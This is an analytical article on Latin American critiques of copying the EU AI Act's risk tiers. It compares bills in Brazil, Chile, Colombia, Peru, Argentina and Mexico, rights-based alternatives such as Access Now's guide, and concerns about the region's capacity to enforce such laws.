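# Latin American critiques of copying the EU AI Act's risk tiers

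## The EU's risk tiers and what Latin American bills took from them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and came into force on 1 August 2024. It is built around risk tiers, legal categories that set the duties for an AI system according to how dangerous its use is, from prohibited down to minimal risk. Since 2023, legislators and governments in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru have drafted texts that sort AI systems in a similar way, and digital-rights groups and legal scholars in the region have criticised them for doing so. Some critics reject risk tiers in principle. Others could accept tiers but doubt that the region has the institutions to run them, or expect borrowed rules to fail against the foreign companies that supply most of the technology.

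Derechos Digitales and Access Now appear often in this debate. Derechos Digitales is a non-profit that has worked across Latin America since 2005, doing research and policy advocacy on human rights in the digital environment. Access Now is an international digital-rights organisation that also works on Latin American policy.

How far the critics' objections apply depends partly on how closely the bills follow the EU AI Act. The bills share its structure, but their contents differ from it more than the word "copy" suggests.

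### The European tiers and their timetable

The AI Act assigns a risk tier to each use of a technology, so the same technology can fall into several tiers. The Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may count as low risk when it unlocks a phone and as high risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public spaces.

The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated matters. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which providers and deployers may sell or use only if they meet special duties. A chatbot carries limited risk, and its provider mainly has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter carries minimal risk and creates no new duties. General-purpose models,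 such as the ones behind today's chatbots, have a separate chapter outside the tiers.

Most of the EU AI Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, and Brazil's emergency aid programme during the COVID-19 pandemic helps to show what that label would mean in practice. Mantilla and Camacho (2026) describe the programme in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a submission from Derechos Digitales to the Organization of American States. A state technology company, Dataprev, selected recipients automatically by matching government databases, without human supervision. The programme reached 67.8 million people. Those it wrongly left out had no administrative appeal and had to go to court.

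In the EU, an AI system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits is a high-risk system. Its provider, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market, would have to manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, here the ministry, would have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of supervision and watch for failures. A public body would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. (Dataprev's matching might escape all this. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, whereas Derechos Digitales counts automated decisions more broadly.)

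Two provisions make the scheme less strict for providers. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside inspector. And if a provider concludes that its listed system poses no significant risk and records its reasons, the high-risk duties do not apply, unless the system profiles people. The fines are large, however, at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, and up to €35 million or 7 percent for prohibited practices.

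As of December 2026, most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, or the "AI Omnibus", postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement in this group. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The European Commission had asked for more time largely because the technical standards that providers need were late.

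The rules at the top of the scheme and some of those at the bottom do apply. The original prohibitions have bound companies and authorities since February 2025. According to Cobalt, another law firm, the Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, although providers had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes two further prohibitions that also took effect on 2 December, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

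According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the amended EU text keeps the risk-based approach. But Chilean or Brazilian legislators who copy the high-risk chapter today would be copying rules that no European authority has yet had to enforce, so there is no record of whether they work.

### How European rules travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper to run than several. It is de jure when states model their own laws on the EU's. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which draws heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is a standard example of de jure influence, and the AI bills would be another. The two forms can occur separately, since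 a country can copy the text of the AI Act without any company extending its European compliance there.

Comparative lawyers use an older and more general term, legal transplant, for a rule taken from one legal system and enacted in another. Alan Watson, who popularized the term in 1974, thought that rules move easily between very different societies and that most legal change happens this way. Otto Kahn-Freund warned in the same year that some rules depend on the distribution of power in the country that made them, and that a receiving country may reject them. Much of the Latin American argument about risk tiers continues that dispute. Most of the texts at issue are still only proposals, since Peru is the only one of the six countries with a general AI law in force.

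### What the bills contain

Mantilla and Camacho divide the region's AI policy into two phases. In the first, from 2018 to mid-2023, governments produced ethical frameworks and national strategies. In the second, bills replicated the European model. The chronology is roughly right, since Brazil's main bill and Chile's first one both date from the first half of 2023, and Peru's Congress passed its law that July. The claim that the bills replicate the European model still needs testing.

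The fullest comparison is *AI Regulation in Latin America*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank. It examines one text from each of six countries and finds a risk-based approach in all of them, "seemingly drawing at least some influence from the EU AI Act". The main features below come from the Forum's companion *Comparative Table*, with Mexico left for later.

| Text | Tiers | Assessments | Authority |
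|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | Excessive, high | Preliminary assessment to find the tier; algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems | A national system (SIA) that the data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates |
| Chile, government bill of May 2024 | Unacceptable, high, limited, no apparent risk | Continuous risk management for high-risk systems | The future data protection agency; an advisory council under the science ministry |
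| Colombia, PL 43/2025 | Prohibited, high, limited, low | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Science ministry; the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce for sanctions |
| Peru, draft regulations of Law 31814 | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | A secretariat of the prime minister's office; Indecopi, the consumer and competition agency, for consumer AI |
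| Argentina, S-2573/2024 | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal or none | Pre-market assessment for all systems | For the executive to decide |

Two of these texts are no longer the latest in their countries. Peru's government adopted final regulations in September 2025, and the table shows the earlier consultation draft. Colombia has a newer bill, Bill 025 of 2026, whose tiers may differ from those in the executive's Bill 43 of 2025.

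Chile's and Brazil's bills differ widely from the EU AI Act on penalties. Chile's would allow fines of up to 20,000 UTM, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The UTM is a tax unit that rises with inflation, and 20,000 UTM is about 1.5 million US dollars. Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it, caps fines at R$50 million per violation (roughly 10 million US dollars) and, for companies, at 2 percent of their turnover in Brazil. Neither bill ties fines to a company's worldwide turnover, as the EU does, and for large foreign providers this may be the most important omission.

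### How close the copies are

Sebastian Smart, a human rights researcher at Anglia Ruskin University, makes the strongest claim of imitation. In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) mapped 77 AI initiatives in 11 countries and studied Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru in more depth. He sees imported legal models as part of a longer history of dependency, in which the region imports its digital skills and infrastructure and, increasingly, its rules. He counted at least 14 bills in Argentina between August 2023 and December 2024, and uses the term "regulatory mimicry" because many of them mirror the structure and language of texts such as the AI Act or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics without adapting them to Argentine law or institutional capacity.

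Both studies probably overstate the resemblance somewhat because of how they chose their material. Smart read each bill as its sponsor introduced it and did not follow later amendments. He would therefore miss changes made in committee, and a bill is likely to resemble its source most when it is first introduced. The Future of Privacy Forum picked texts that met at least one of three tests, one of which was similarity in scope and provisions to the region's more advanced proposals, so its sample was chosen partly for likeness. Several of the 14 Argentine bills in Smart's count make narrow changes to the criminal code, on deepfakes or sexual violence for instance, and have little to do with risk tiers.

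Wording is a better test of copying, though it can mislead too. The presidential message that opens Chile's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (Presidencia de la República de Chile, 2024) describes AI as machine-based systems that infer from inputs an output such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual spaces. The AI Act lists the same four outputs in the same order. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies to which Chile belongs, had published nearly the same sentence in 2023, so the EU and Chile may have shared a source.

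The list of who owes duties is stronger evidence of borrowing from the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Brazilian and Chilean bills both define AI operators as the supplier, implementer, authorised representative, importer and distributor of a system. This list comes from EU product-safety law, which had to cover goods moving between countries in a single market. Brazil and Chile had no obvious reason to arrive at it independently.

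The basic structure is therefore European, but the drafters changed several parts of it. The AI Act defines its high-risk uses mainly through a list in an annex. Peru's draft regulations take a similar approach, listing biometric identification, critical infrastructure, school admissions and employment decisions, among others. Brazil's bill instead gives the authority at least ten criteria for classifying systems, such as whether a system unlawfully impairs access to essential services or is too opaque to audit. This makes the high-risk tier easier to extend to new uses, but it also makes it harder for companies and affected people to know in advance how a system will be classified.

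Under Chile's bill, each company would classify its own systems against a list still to come, with no certification or analysis before they reach the market, according to the Chilean newspaper Semanario Local. The government presented this as a lighter alternative to prior approval. The approach is closer to Europe's than that suggests, because European providers also classify their own systems and in most cases certify them too, but Chile's version drops the formal assessment before sale. Argentina's bill, by contrast, would make every developer and user of AI enter its systems in a national registry, whatever their risk, with details of their purpose and algorithmic structure.

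Mexico's bill is the most unusual. It has tiers named unacceptable, high and limited, but the Future of Privacy Forum found no explicit ban attached to the unacceptable tier. The bill also appears to reserve high-risk systems for public security bodies and the armed forces, whereas the AI Act applies that label to uses that need special care, prominently including police uses. Counting tiers would class the bill as a copy of the AI Act even though its tiers work differently, so the count is not a reliable test.

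Brazil made the most substantial addition, a chapter of rights for people affected by AI systems. At every level of risk, they have the right to know beforehand that they are dealing with an AI system, as well as rights to privacy, human participation in decisions, non-discrimination and the correction of bias. If a system is high-risk or produces relevant legal effects, they may also demand an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions and a right to complain to an authority, but its rights are less extensive. The Brazilian chapter draws more on the country's data protection law, which already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions but does not require a human to carry it out.

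Trade secrets limit the right to an explanation, and an operator can avoid human review if it shows that review is impossible or would take disproportionate effort and offers another effective way to re-examine the decision. Even so, the rights in Brazil's bill apply across all tiers, which partly answers the criticism that tiers make protection depend on a label.

Brazil's list of prohibited uses is also longer than the European original. It includes autonomous weapons, whereas the AI Act excludes military systems from its scope. It also includes systems that produce or spread sexual abuse material involving minors. The Brazilian Senate passed its bill in December 2024, almost exactly two years before the EU's own prohibition on systems that generate such material took effect.

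### Whether the model will take root

EU-style law may never bind anyone in most of Latin America, in which case the faults of the copied bills would hardly matter. Events in 2026 offer some support for this view.

Brazil's Senate approved PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, with some support from civil society. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights organisations, told Brasil de Fato that the text secured a minimum of safety and urgently needed to pass, though she wanted further changes. A special committee in the Chamber of Deputies then held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has catalogued. The government added a companion bill to create the supervisory system, according to a column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). The columnist feared that a law meant to bring predictability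 would reduce it. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

Colombia is further from a law. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported in late August that AI regulation was on the new De La Espriella government's agenda and that the discussion was up to Congress. In early October, Lozano (2026) wrote in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that Congress had let the only AI regulation bill lapse without a debate or a vote.

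Peru has gone furthest in legislating on AI, but its statute, Law 31814, is a poor example of copying the EU AI Act. The law is short, and its stated purpose is to promote AI for economic and social development. It provides for safeguards in proportion to risk but leaves the regulations to define the tiers.

The model faces an open challenge in Chile. The Boric government sent its bill to Congress in May 2024, and legislators merged it with one from 2023. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) analyses the combined text critically. After the government changed, President Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the inherited bill "incongruente" and objected that it rested on European legislation centred on risk prevention and prohibitions (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). She looked to the United States and Singapore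 instead. By October she was preparing a replacement with no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

She and the rights groups both object to a European import, but she thinks the tiers restrict too much, while critics who reject tiers in principle think they permit too much. If her view prevailed, Chile would lose the tiers without gaining the rights those critics want in their place. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) cites experts who describe the difficulty as cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

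She may not win. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry and other parts of her own government raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, notably to a generous tax write-off for technology firms. The Senate's science committee waited for the replacement text, but it did not arrive. In November the committee unanimously approved the existing four-tier bill in general, CNN Chile reported, which sent it to the full Senate. The committee provisionally gave the government and senators until 4 December to propose amendments.

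## The argument that risk tiers make rights negotiable

Access Now advises Latin American legislators to leave risk tiers out of their AI laws. Its short guide by Giandana Gigena, *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, lists three things that such a law should not contain: text drafted by generative AI, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and regulation by level of risk. The guide builds on Giandana Gigena's *Radiografía normativa* (2024), a regional report covering bills in eight countries.

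Critics argue that risk tiers treat human rights guarantees as something to balance against other values, such as innovation. They hold that these guarantees are not negotiable and that nothing justifies weakening them. They conclude that the mere possibility that a system will infringe fundamental rights is reason enough not to deploy it, however innovative it may be.

Giandana Gigena also advises against importing the EU law, because it responds to a different context and European civil society has criticised it too. According to the regional report, a system that does no harm in one country may do harm in another with deeper inequality or entrenched discrimination, so a European list of dangerous uses may miss some that are dangerous in Latin America. Amunátegui and colleagues, however, want Chile's rules to share some standards with other countries' laws so that the laws can work together.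 This is a reason to follow foreign models in some respects, but not necessarily to copy their tiers.

The argument comes partly from Europe. The guide cites *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021), which Access Now's Brussels staff wrote before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. In 2024, Leufer and Hidvegi argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act departs from the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and protects people less well as a result. They also expected the Brussels effect to spread the Act's approach.

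González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) share this worry in *Gobernanza global de la IA*, which maps AI rules worldwide for a centre on freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. They found a clear trend towards risk-centred rules that mention human rights but tend to treat them as secondary.

### Whether tiers trade rights against innovation

The premise about balancing fairly describes the Commission's aims. According to the 2021 Access Now article, the Commission put innovation and wider use of AI first in its 2020 White Paper and wanted to protect rights only in ways that would not stifle innovation. Supporters of tiers are open about such trade-offs. Ebers (2024) defends risk-based regulation as the right approach in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and links it to avoiding over-regulation and keeping legislation proportionate.

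The finished Act leaves less to negotiate than this suggests. A company cannot escape the high-risk duties by showing that its product is useful. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wants the benefits of AI systems explicitly weighed against the risks and complains that this "isn't the case yet". Legislators did most of that balancing when they assigned uses to tiers.

Article 9 of the AI Act is probably the best evidence that risk tiers make rights negotiable. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks, including those to fundamental rights, until the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. In a 2021 article, Access Now had warned that companies would weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights, and that they had an interest in playing the risks down.

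Scholars disagree about how far rights shape the Act. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that fundamental rights are central to the Act's risk-based framework, and Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU risk regulation generally is increasingly based on constitutional values. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, reject the view that EU policy is based on rights. But even if Pavlidis is right about the Act's purpose, the provider decides how much risk to rights is acceptable.

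### Whether rights allow any balancing

Human rights law lets governments limit many rights, including privacy and freedom of assembly, so the claim that rights never allow balancing is wrong as a statement of law. Some rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. For rights that can be limited, the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's main human rights treaty, requires any limit to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

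Access Now uses this test itself. Giandana Gigena would ban systems that pose an "excessive or disproportionate" risk to fundamental rights, which requires someone to judge whether a risk is proportionate. A joint civil-society statement of November 2021, which Amnesty International (2021) published and Access Now promoted, relies on the necessity and proportionality requirements of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It even calls for more prohibitions under "unacceptable risk".

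The 2021 Access Now article makes a better version of the argument. It objects specifically to balancing rights against companies' interests, and a company's wish to sell a product is a much weaker reason to limit someone's privacy than another person's safety. The article also uses the GDPR to show how a law can take account of risk without making rights depend on it. Under the GDPR, people keep their rights over their data however low the risk, while the level of risk affects some of the duties of whoever processes the data. The EU's data protection authorities insisted on this during the GDPR negotiations.

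Defenders of the AI Act can answer that its tiers add to existing rights. According to its preamble, a high-risk label does not make a use lawful. A ministry that meets every high-risk duty still needs a legal basis for its system and must still respect data protection law and the constitution.

This answer is weaker in countries where existing law is weak. Mantilla and Camacho reported in March 2026 that Honduras, Guatemala, Bolivia and Venezuela still had no data protection law. Giandana Gigena wants governments to pass or update such laws before they turn to AI, and these gaps are a good reason to do so.

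The remaining premise, that a possible violation is enough to stop deployment, would prohibit nearly everything if legislators took it literally. Even a spam filter can block a lawful message and so interfere with free expression. Giandana Gigena does not apply the rule so strictly. The same guide calls for supervised test environments where developers work out how to reduce risks, and a public register of systems classed as "high risk". If a possible violation always ruled out deployment, there would be few such systems to register. The register also requires somebody to sort systems by risk, which the guide tells legislators to avoid.

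The 2021 Access Now article offers a way to reconcile these demands. Anyone who wanted to develop or use any AI system, public or private, would first have to show through a human rights impact assessment that it did not violate rights. Some form of risk assessment could then determine the consequences. Access Now would therefore still sort systems by risk, but only after someone had studied each one.

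The order matters because legislators who sort uses in advance can get them wrong, and a dangerous system classed as low risk then escapes scrutiny. The article's example is software that guesses gender from faces, which systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, though many people consider it trivial. Assessing everything means a great deal of work on harmless systems, and the guide offers no lighter procedure for them.

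One compromise would replace the fixed list of high-risk uses with a general test. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, thinks this would have been the better option. Brazil's bill comes close, with criteria for high risk and a preliminary assessment to determine a system's tier. But Mantilla and Camacho report that pressure from large technology companies made mandatory rights assessments optional before the Senate vote. This gives some support to Access Now's fear that rights become negotiable, although the companies won the change in the legislature and could weaken a law without tiers in the same way.

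The tiers also include outright bans, which are hard to describe as negotiable. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe the AI Act as a mixture of bans, risk regulation and self-regulation. In 2021, Access Now's staff argued that no safeguard could make some uses acceptable, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). The Commission's proposal two months later included some prohibitions. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi said that the proposed Act fell short of the organisation's original expectations but contained "very important safeguards". How much the bans protect people depends largely on their exceptions.

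### Exceptions for security and migration

If legislators choose tiers anyway, Giandana Gigena urges them to allow no exceptions for national security or migration control. Such exceptions let authorities deploy systems that the law treats as high or unacceptable risk. The guide also opposes prohibitions that apply only when a system may cause harm, since an authority can deny the harm. Giandana Gigena describes both types of clause as road maps for avoiding the law.

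The AI Act has exceptions of this sort. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. It prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Many migration systems count as high-risk, but authorities register them in a non-public part of the EU database.

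Latin American drafters have copied some of these exceptions and widened others. Giandana Gigena criticises a 2023 Uruguayan bill whose labelling duty would not apply to AI used to detect and prosecute crime. The wording closely follows the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The Brazilian Senate's text prohibits real-time biometric identification in public but lets the police use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants, even if the crime is not serious.

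The Brazilian exception covers one of the technology's main uses in the region. AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital-rights groups that includes Derechos Digitales, has surveyed government projects twice. According to Mantilla and Camacho, it found 38 facial-recognition initiatives from 2017 to 2019 and another 45 from 2021 to 2025. The newer ones serve three main purposes: public security, including the search for fugitives; traffic security, including the recognition of number plates; and migration and border control. (The European Union helps to pay for some of the border technology through a programme called EUROFRONT.)

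Mantilla and Camacho see a clear increase in governments' interest in facial recognition. The figures show that the technology is still spreading, but not that it is speeding up, since 45 projects in about five years is a slower pace than the earlier 38 in about three. The figures are probably far too low, since O Panóptico, a Brazilian monitoring project, has recorded more than 516 facial-recognition initiatives in Brazil alone. Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026) notes that AlSur had difficulty getting official information.

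Most of these projects began without the legal basis that human rights law requires. UNAM's *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a summary of AlSur's earlier survey, reports that most had no specific legislation and that governments had not consulted the public. In a submission on counter-terrorism, CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) write that governments in the region are adopting AI above all for surveillance and intelligence, and that counter-terrorism rules permit any technology in that field. A broad security exception would therefore exempt much of what Latin American states do with AI.

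Courts can sometimes stop such systems without an AI law. In 2022 a court suspended the facial-recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives, after CELS and other organisations sued. Mantilla and Camacho report that the list of wanted people had about 40,000 names, while the organisations accused the city of processing the biometric data of more than 7.5 million people. The suspension was based on constitutional rights, but its effect was local, and Clarín reports that similar systems are advancing in several Argentine provinces.

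The evidence against security exceptions is strong, but laws without risk tiers contain them too. The GDPR, which Access Now holds up as a model, does not cover national security and leaves policing to a separate directive. Brazil's data protection law excludes processing solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation. Replacing tiers with a rights-based law would therefore remove the problem only if legislators also refused these exceptions.

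### What Access Now proposes instead

The guide's alternative centres on a human rights impact assessment before anyone deploys any AI system. Those responsible would repeat the assessment throughout the system's life and involve people from the groups the system affects. The public register would cover every system the state develops or uses, whatever its risk, and high-risk private systems. It would list each system's purpose, data, technical documentation and security measures, and explain how people can exercise their rights.

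Giandana Gigena would also make providers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even when they were not at fault, and suggests compulsory insurance. Strict liability would help people who cannot show negligence inside a company, though they would normally still have to show that the system caused the harm. The guide would also give anyone with a legitimate interest a right to an explanation, which would support such claims. It places strict liability on providers and developers and does not mention the public bodies that use their systems.

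### A worked example: Alerta Niñez

Chile's Alerta Niñez is a useful test because its purpose is to protect rights. It produces an index of each child's risk of having their rights violated, and local children's offices use it to decide which cases to handle first. Mantilla and Camacho list child-protection services, school records, the state's register of households and neighbourhood crime statistics among its data sources. The system was still a pilot when Derechos Digitales studied it in 2021, and officials declined to release information for that reason. The tender had set no basic criteria for transparency, fairness, data governance or accountability.

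Alerta Niñez would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The closest entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses covers essential public benefits and services. If an office has too few staff to reach everyone, the ranking largely determines who gets help, although the ministry could argue that Alerta Niñez only ranks cases and does not decide who qualifies. The exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk would not apply, because Alerta Niñez profiles individual children.

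Chile's bill would probably lead to the same result in fewer steps. As the government introduced it, the bill defines high-risk systems as those that may harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights, according to Carey's *Ingresa a la Cámara de Diputados proyecto de ley* (2024). The official list might still leave out Alerta Niñez.

A ban is less likely under either text, though Chile's comes closer. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that classify people by behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics, but only if detrimental or discriminatory treatment follows, which is the kind of condition Giandana Gigena warns about. The ministry would say that a high score brings help, but a family that gets an unwanted visit from officials might consider the visit detrimental.

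| | AI Act | Chile's bill | Access Now's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | The provider checks its own compliance; the ministry assesses effects on fundamental rights | The operator classifies the system itself, without prior certification | An impact assessment that involves children and families |
| Main continuing duties | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Risk management, data governance, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity | Repeated impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and security |
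| Information for families | Notice that the ministry uses the system; an explanation of certain decisions | Transparency duties | A public register entry; an explanation on request |
| Reason to stop | A prohibited use or a breach of the duties | A prohibited use or a breach of the duties | An excessive or disproportionate risk to rights |

The AI Act would also require the provider to consider effects on people under 18. Both laws would have addressed some of the tender's failings, notably on data governance. But Carey notes that Chile's bill excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so officials might again argue that a pilot falls outside the rules. The AI Act's similar exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under the guide, the ministry would have to put Alerta Niñez on the public register simply because the state runs it.

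The guide's strictest rule would stop the system, because a wrong score could expose a family to an unjustified intrusion. But a child whose danger goes unnoticed may suffer abuse, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges states to protect children from it. Rights are at stake on both sides, so somebody has to weigh them. The guide's impact assessment would allow this, with families taking part and a ban as a possible outcome. The AI Act's assessment requires the ministry to describe the risks and its plans for dealing with them, but sets no level of risk at which the ministry must abandon the system.

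## The argument that the institutions to run the tiers are missing

People who accept risk tiers may still doubt that a Latin American government could run them. Running them means deciding which systems are high-risk, checking the documentation that providers and deployers produce, inspecting systems in use and punishing those who break the rules. The EU gives this work to national authorities. Standards bodies support them by turning the AI Act's general duties into technical specifications, and accredited assessors examine some systems before sale. According to the critics, most Latin American states have no equivalent institutions, or only weak ones. A copied law would then have no practical effect, or it would burden only the organisations that try to comply, since the rest could ignore it at little risk.

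Critics who make this argument say these states lack institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, budget, legal powers and independence that an authority needs to enforce a law. The Colombian lawyer Daniel Arias Rivera makes the fullest case in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (2026). The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati makes a similar argument in a Brookings commentary, *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025). He writes that many countries in the region lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems, enforce compliance or assess algorithmic risks. Both would still single out high-risk systems for special attention.

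The argument applies to any demanding AI law. A law that treats all systems alike may need more capacity than one with tiers, because a small authority can at least use tiers to decide where to look first. Chile's 2023 bill had risk categories but would also have made everyone obtain permission from a new national commission before developing, selling or using any AI system. *The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026), a study in the University of Bologna Law Review, criticises that procedure as rigid. Access Now's proposal to assess every system would raise a similar problem, because somebody would have to check the assessments.

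### One job-matching system, step by step

Brazil's public employment service, SINE, shows how much work supervising a single system can involve. It uses AI to match workers with vacancies and to sort them by skill, which also informs training policy. The government introduced these tools through a 2020 cooperation agreement with Microsoft. According to Mantilla and Camacho, workers did not seem to understand the system's rules and could not contest its results. The system would probably be high-risk under Brazil's bill, which would put the data protection authority, the ANPD, in charge of coordinating AI supervision.

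Before it opened a file on SINE, the ANPD would have to join other regulators in writing binding rules on what an impact assessment must contain, how operators report serious incidents and how high-risk systems obtain certification.

The ministry in charge of SINE would make the preliminary assessment and would have a reason to choose a lower tier. The ANPD would then have to check the classification, and would need someone who understood job matching well enough to disagree with the ministry.

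The bill would let the ANPD demand information about a public system's purpose, data and development, though Microsoft might hold some of it. An analyst would have to read the impact assessment and judge whether the ministry had tested for the likely harms, such as long-term unemployed people falling steadily down the rankings. The analyst could not settle that from documents alone, and an audit would require records of past matches, statisticians to analyse them and a secure place to keep the data. The ANPD could accredit private firms or research institutes to do the audit, but then it would have to supervise them.

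If the audit found discrimination, the ANPD would have to order a correction and be ready to defend the order in court. The bill gives the ANPD itself the power to impose sanctions where no sector regulator exists, which is probably the case for public job matching. The ANPD would then be acting against a ministry of the same federal government, which takes independence as well as expertise. Meanwhile, it would have to handle complaints, including anonymous ones. A major update to the system could mean repeating much of the work.

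A European authority would face most of the same tasks, but it could use common technical standards once they are ready and share expertise with 26 other countries.

### Bill 025 and the ministry's list

The congressional caucus of Colombia's left-wing Historic Pact introduced Bill 025 of 2026 before the party left government. The bill would require impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for AI systems that may significantly affect fundamental rights, and would penalize those who do not comply. Arias Rivera calls the bill's purpose legitimate and its main measures possibly reasonable in principle, but asks who would carry out the measures, how those responsible would divide the work and what resources they would have.

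He recommends that Colombia adopt the EU's risk-based approach and its clearer division of duties between providers and deployers, but adapt the requirements to the country's institutions and technology. He expects that unadapted requirements would be impossible for local companies and public bodies to meet and would do little to restrain the foreign developers of the most powerful systems.

Arias Rivera supports the argument with two judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights: *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, on a forced disappearance, and *Suárez Peralta v. Ecuador*, on medical negligence. He cites them to distinguish recognising a right from creating the conditions that guarantee it. He argues that a duty no authority can monitor or enforce risks becoming little more than a declaration. But the judgments also help the bill's defenders, because if states must create the conditions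 for rights, weak institutions are a reason to build stronger ones rather than to leave people unprotected.

Arias Rivera worries more specifically about the power to decide which systems are high-risk. Article 5 of the bill sets out the categories and general criteria, but leaves the national AI authority to draw up and revise the list of high-risk uses. The authority would have to consult the public and give reasons. Article 7 makes the science ministry that authority and allows it to issue binding technical recommendations on a system's level of risk. The ministry could therefore change who has the heaviest duties without going back to Congress, although other authorities would keep the final powers of intervention. Arias Rivera accepts that technical expertise is indispensable, but wants clear criteria in the law and effective review of the ministry's decisions.

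The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the Act already names, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those on the list. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change. Colombia's Congress could write comparable limits into Article 5 of the bill and still let the ministry keep the list up to date.

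The choice of ministry is harder to defend. The previous government's bill, PL 43/2025, made the same choice, and the ministry's summary, MinCiencias (2025), listed coordinating policy and classifying risks among the authority's tasks. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a discussion forum that two Colombian universities organise, told Congress that the ministry should not have the role. Its participants argued that the ministry lacks AI specialists, testing facilities, a dedicated budget and operational autonomy. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the ministry would both promote and police AI.

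Congress shelved that bill on 19 June 2026, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026), but the objections apply equally to Bill 025. The objections are limited as evidence. The forum describes a consensus across several working groups, but only 35 of the 135 people who joined the main online session stayed to the end, and the submission omits the number of specialists the ministry employs. The conflict of interest is easier to establish because it follows from the ministry's two roles.

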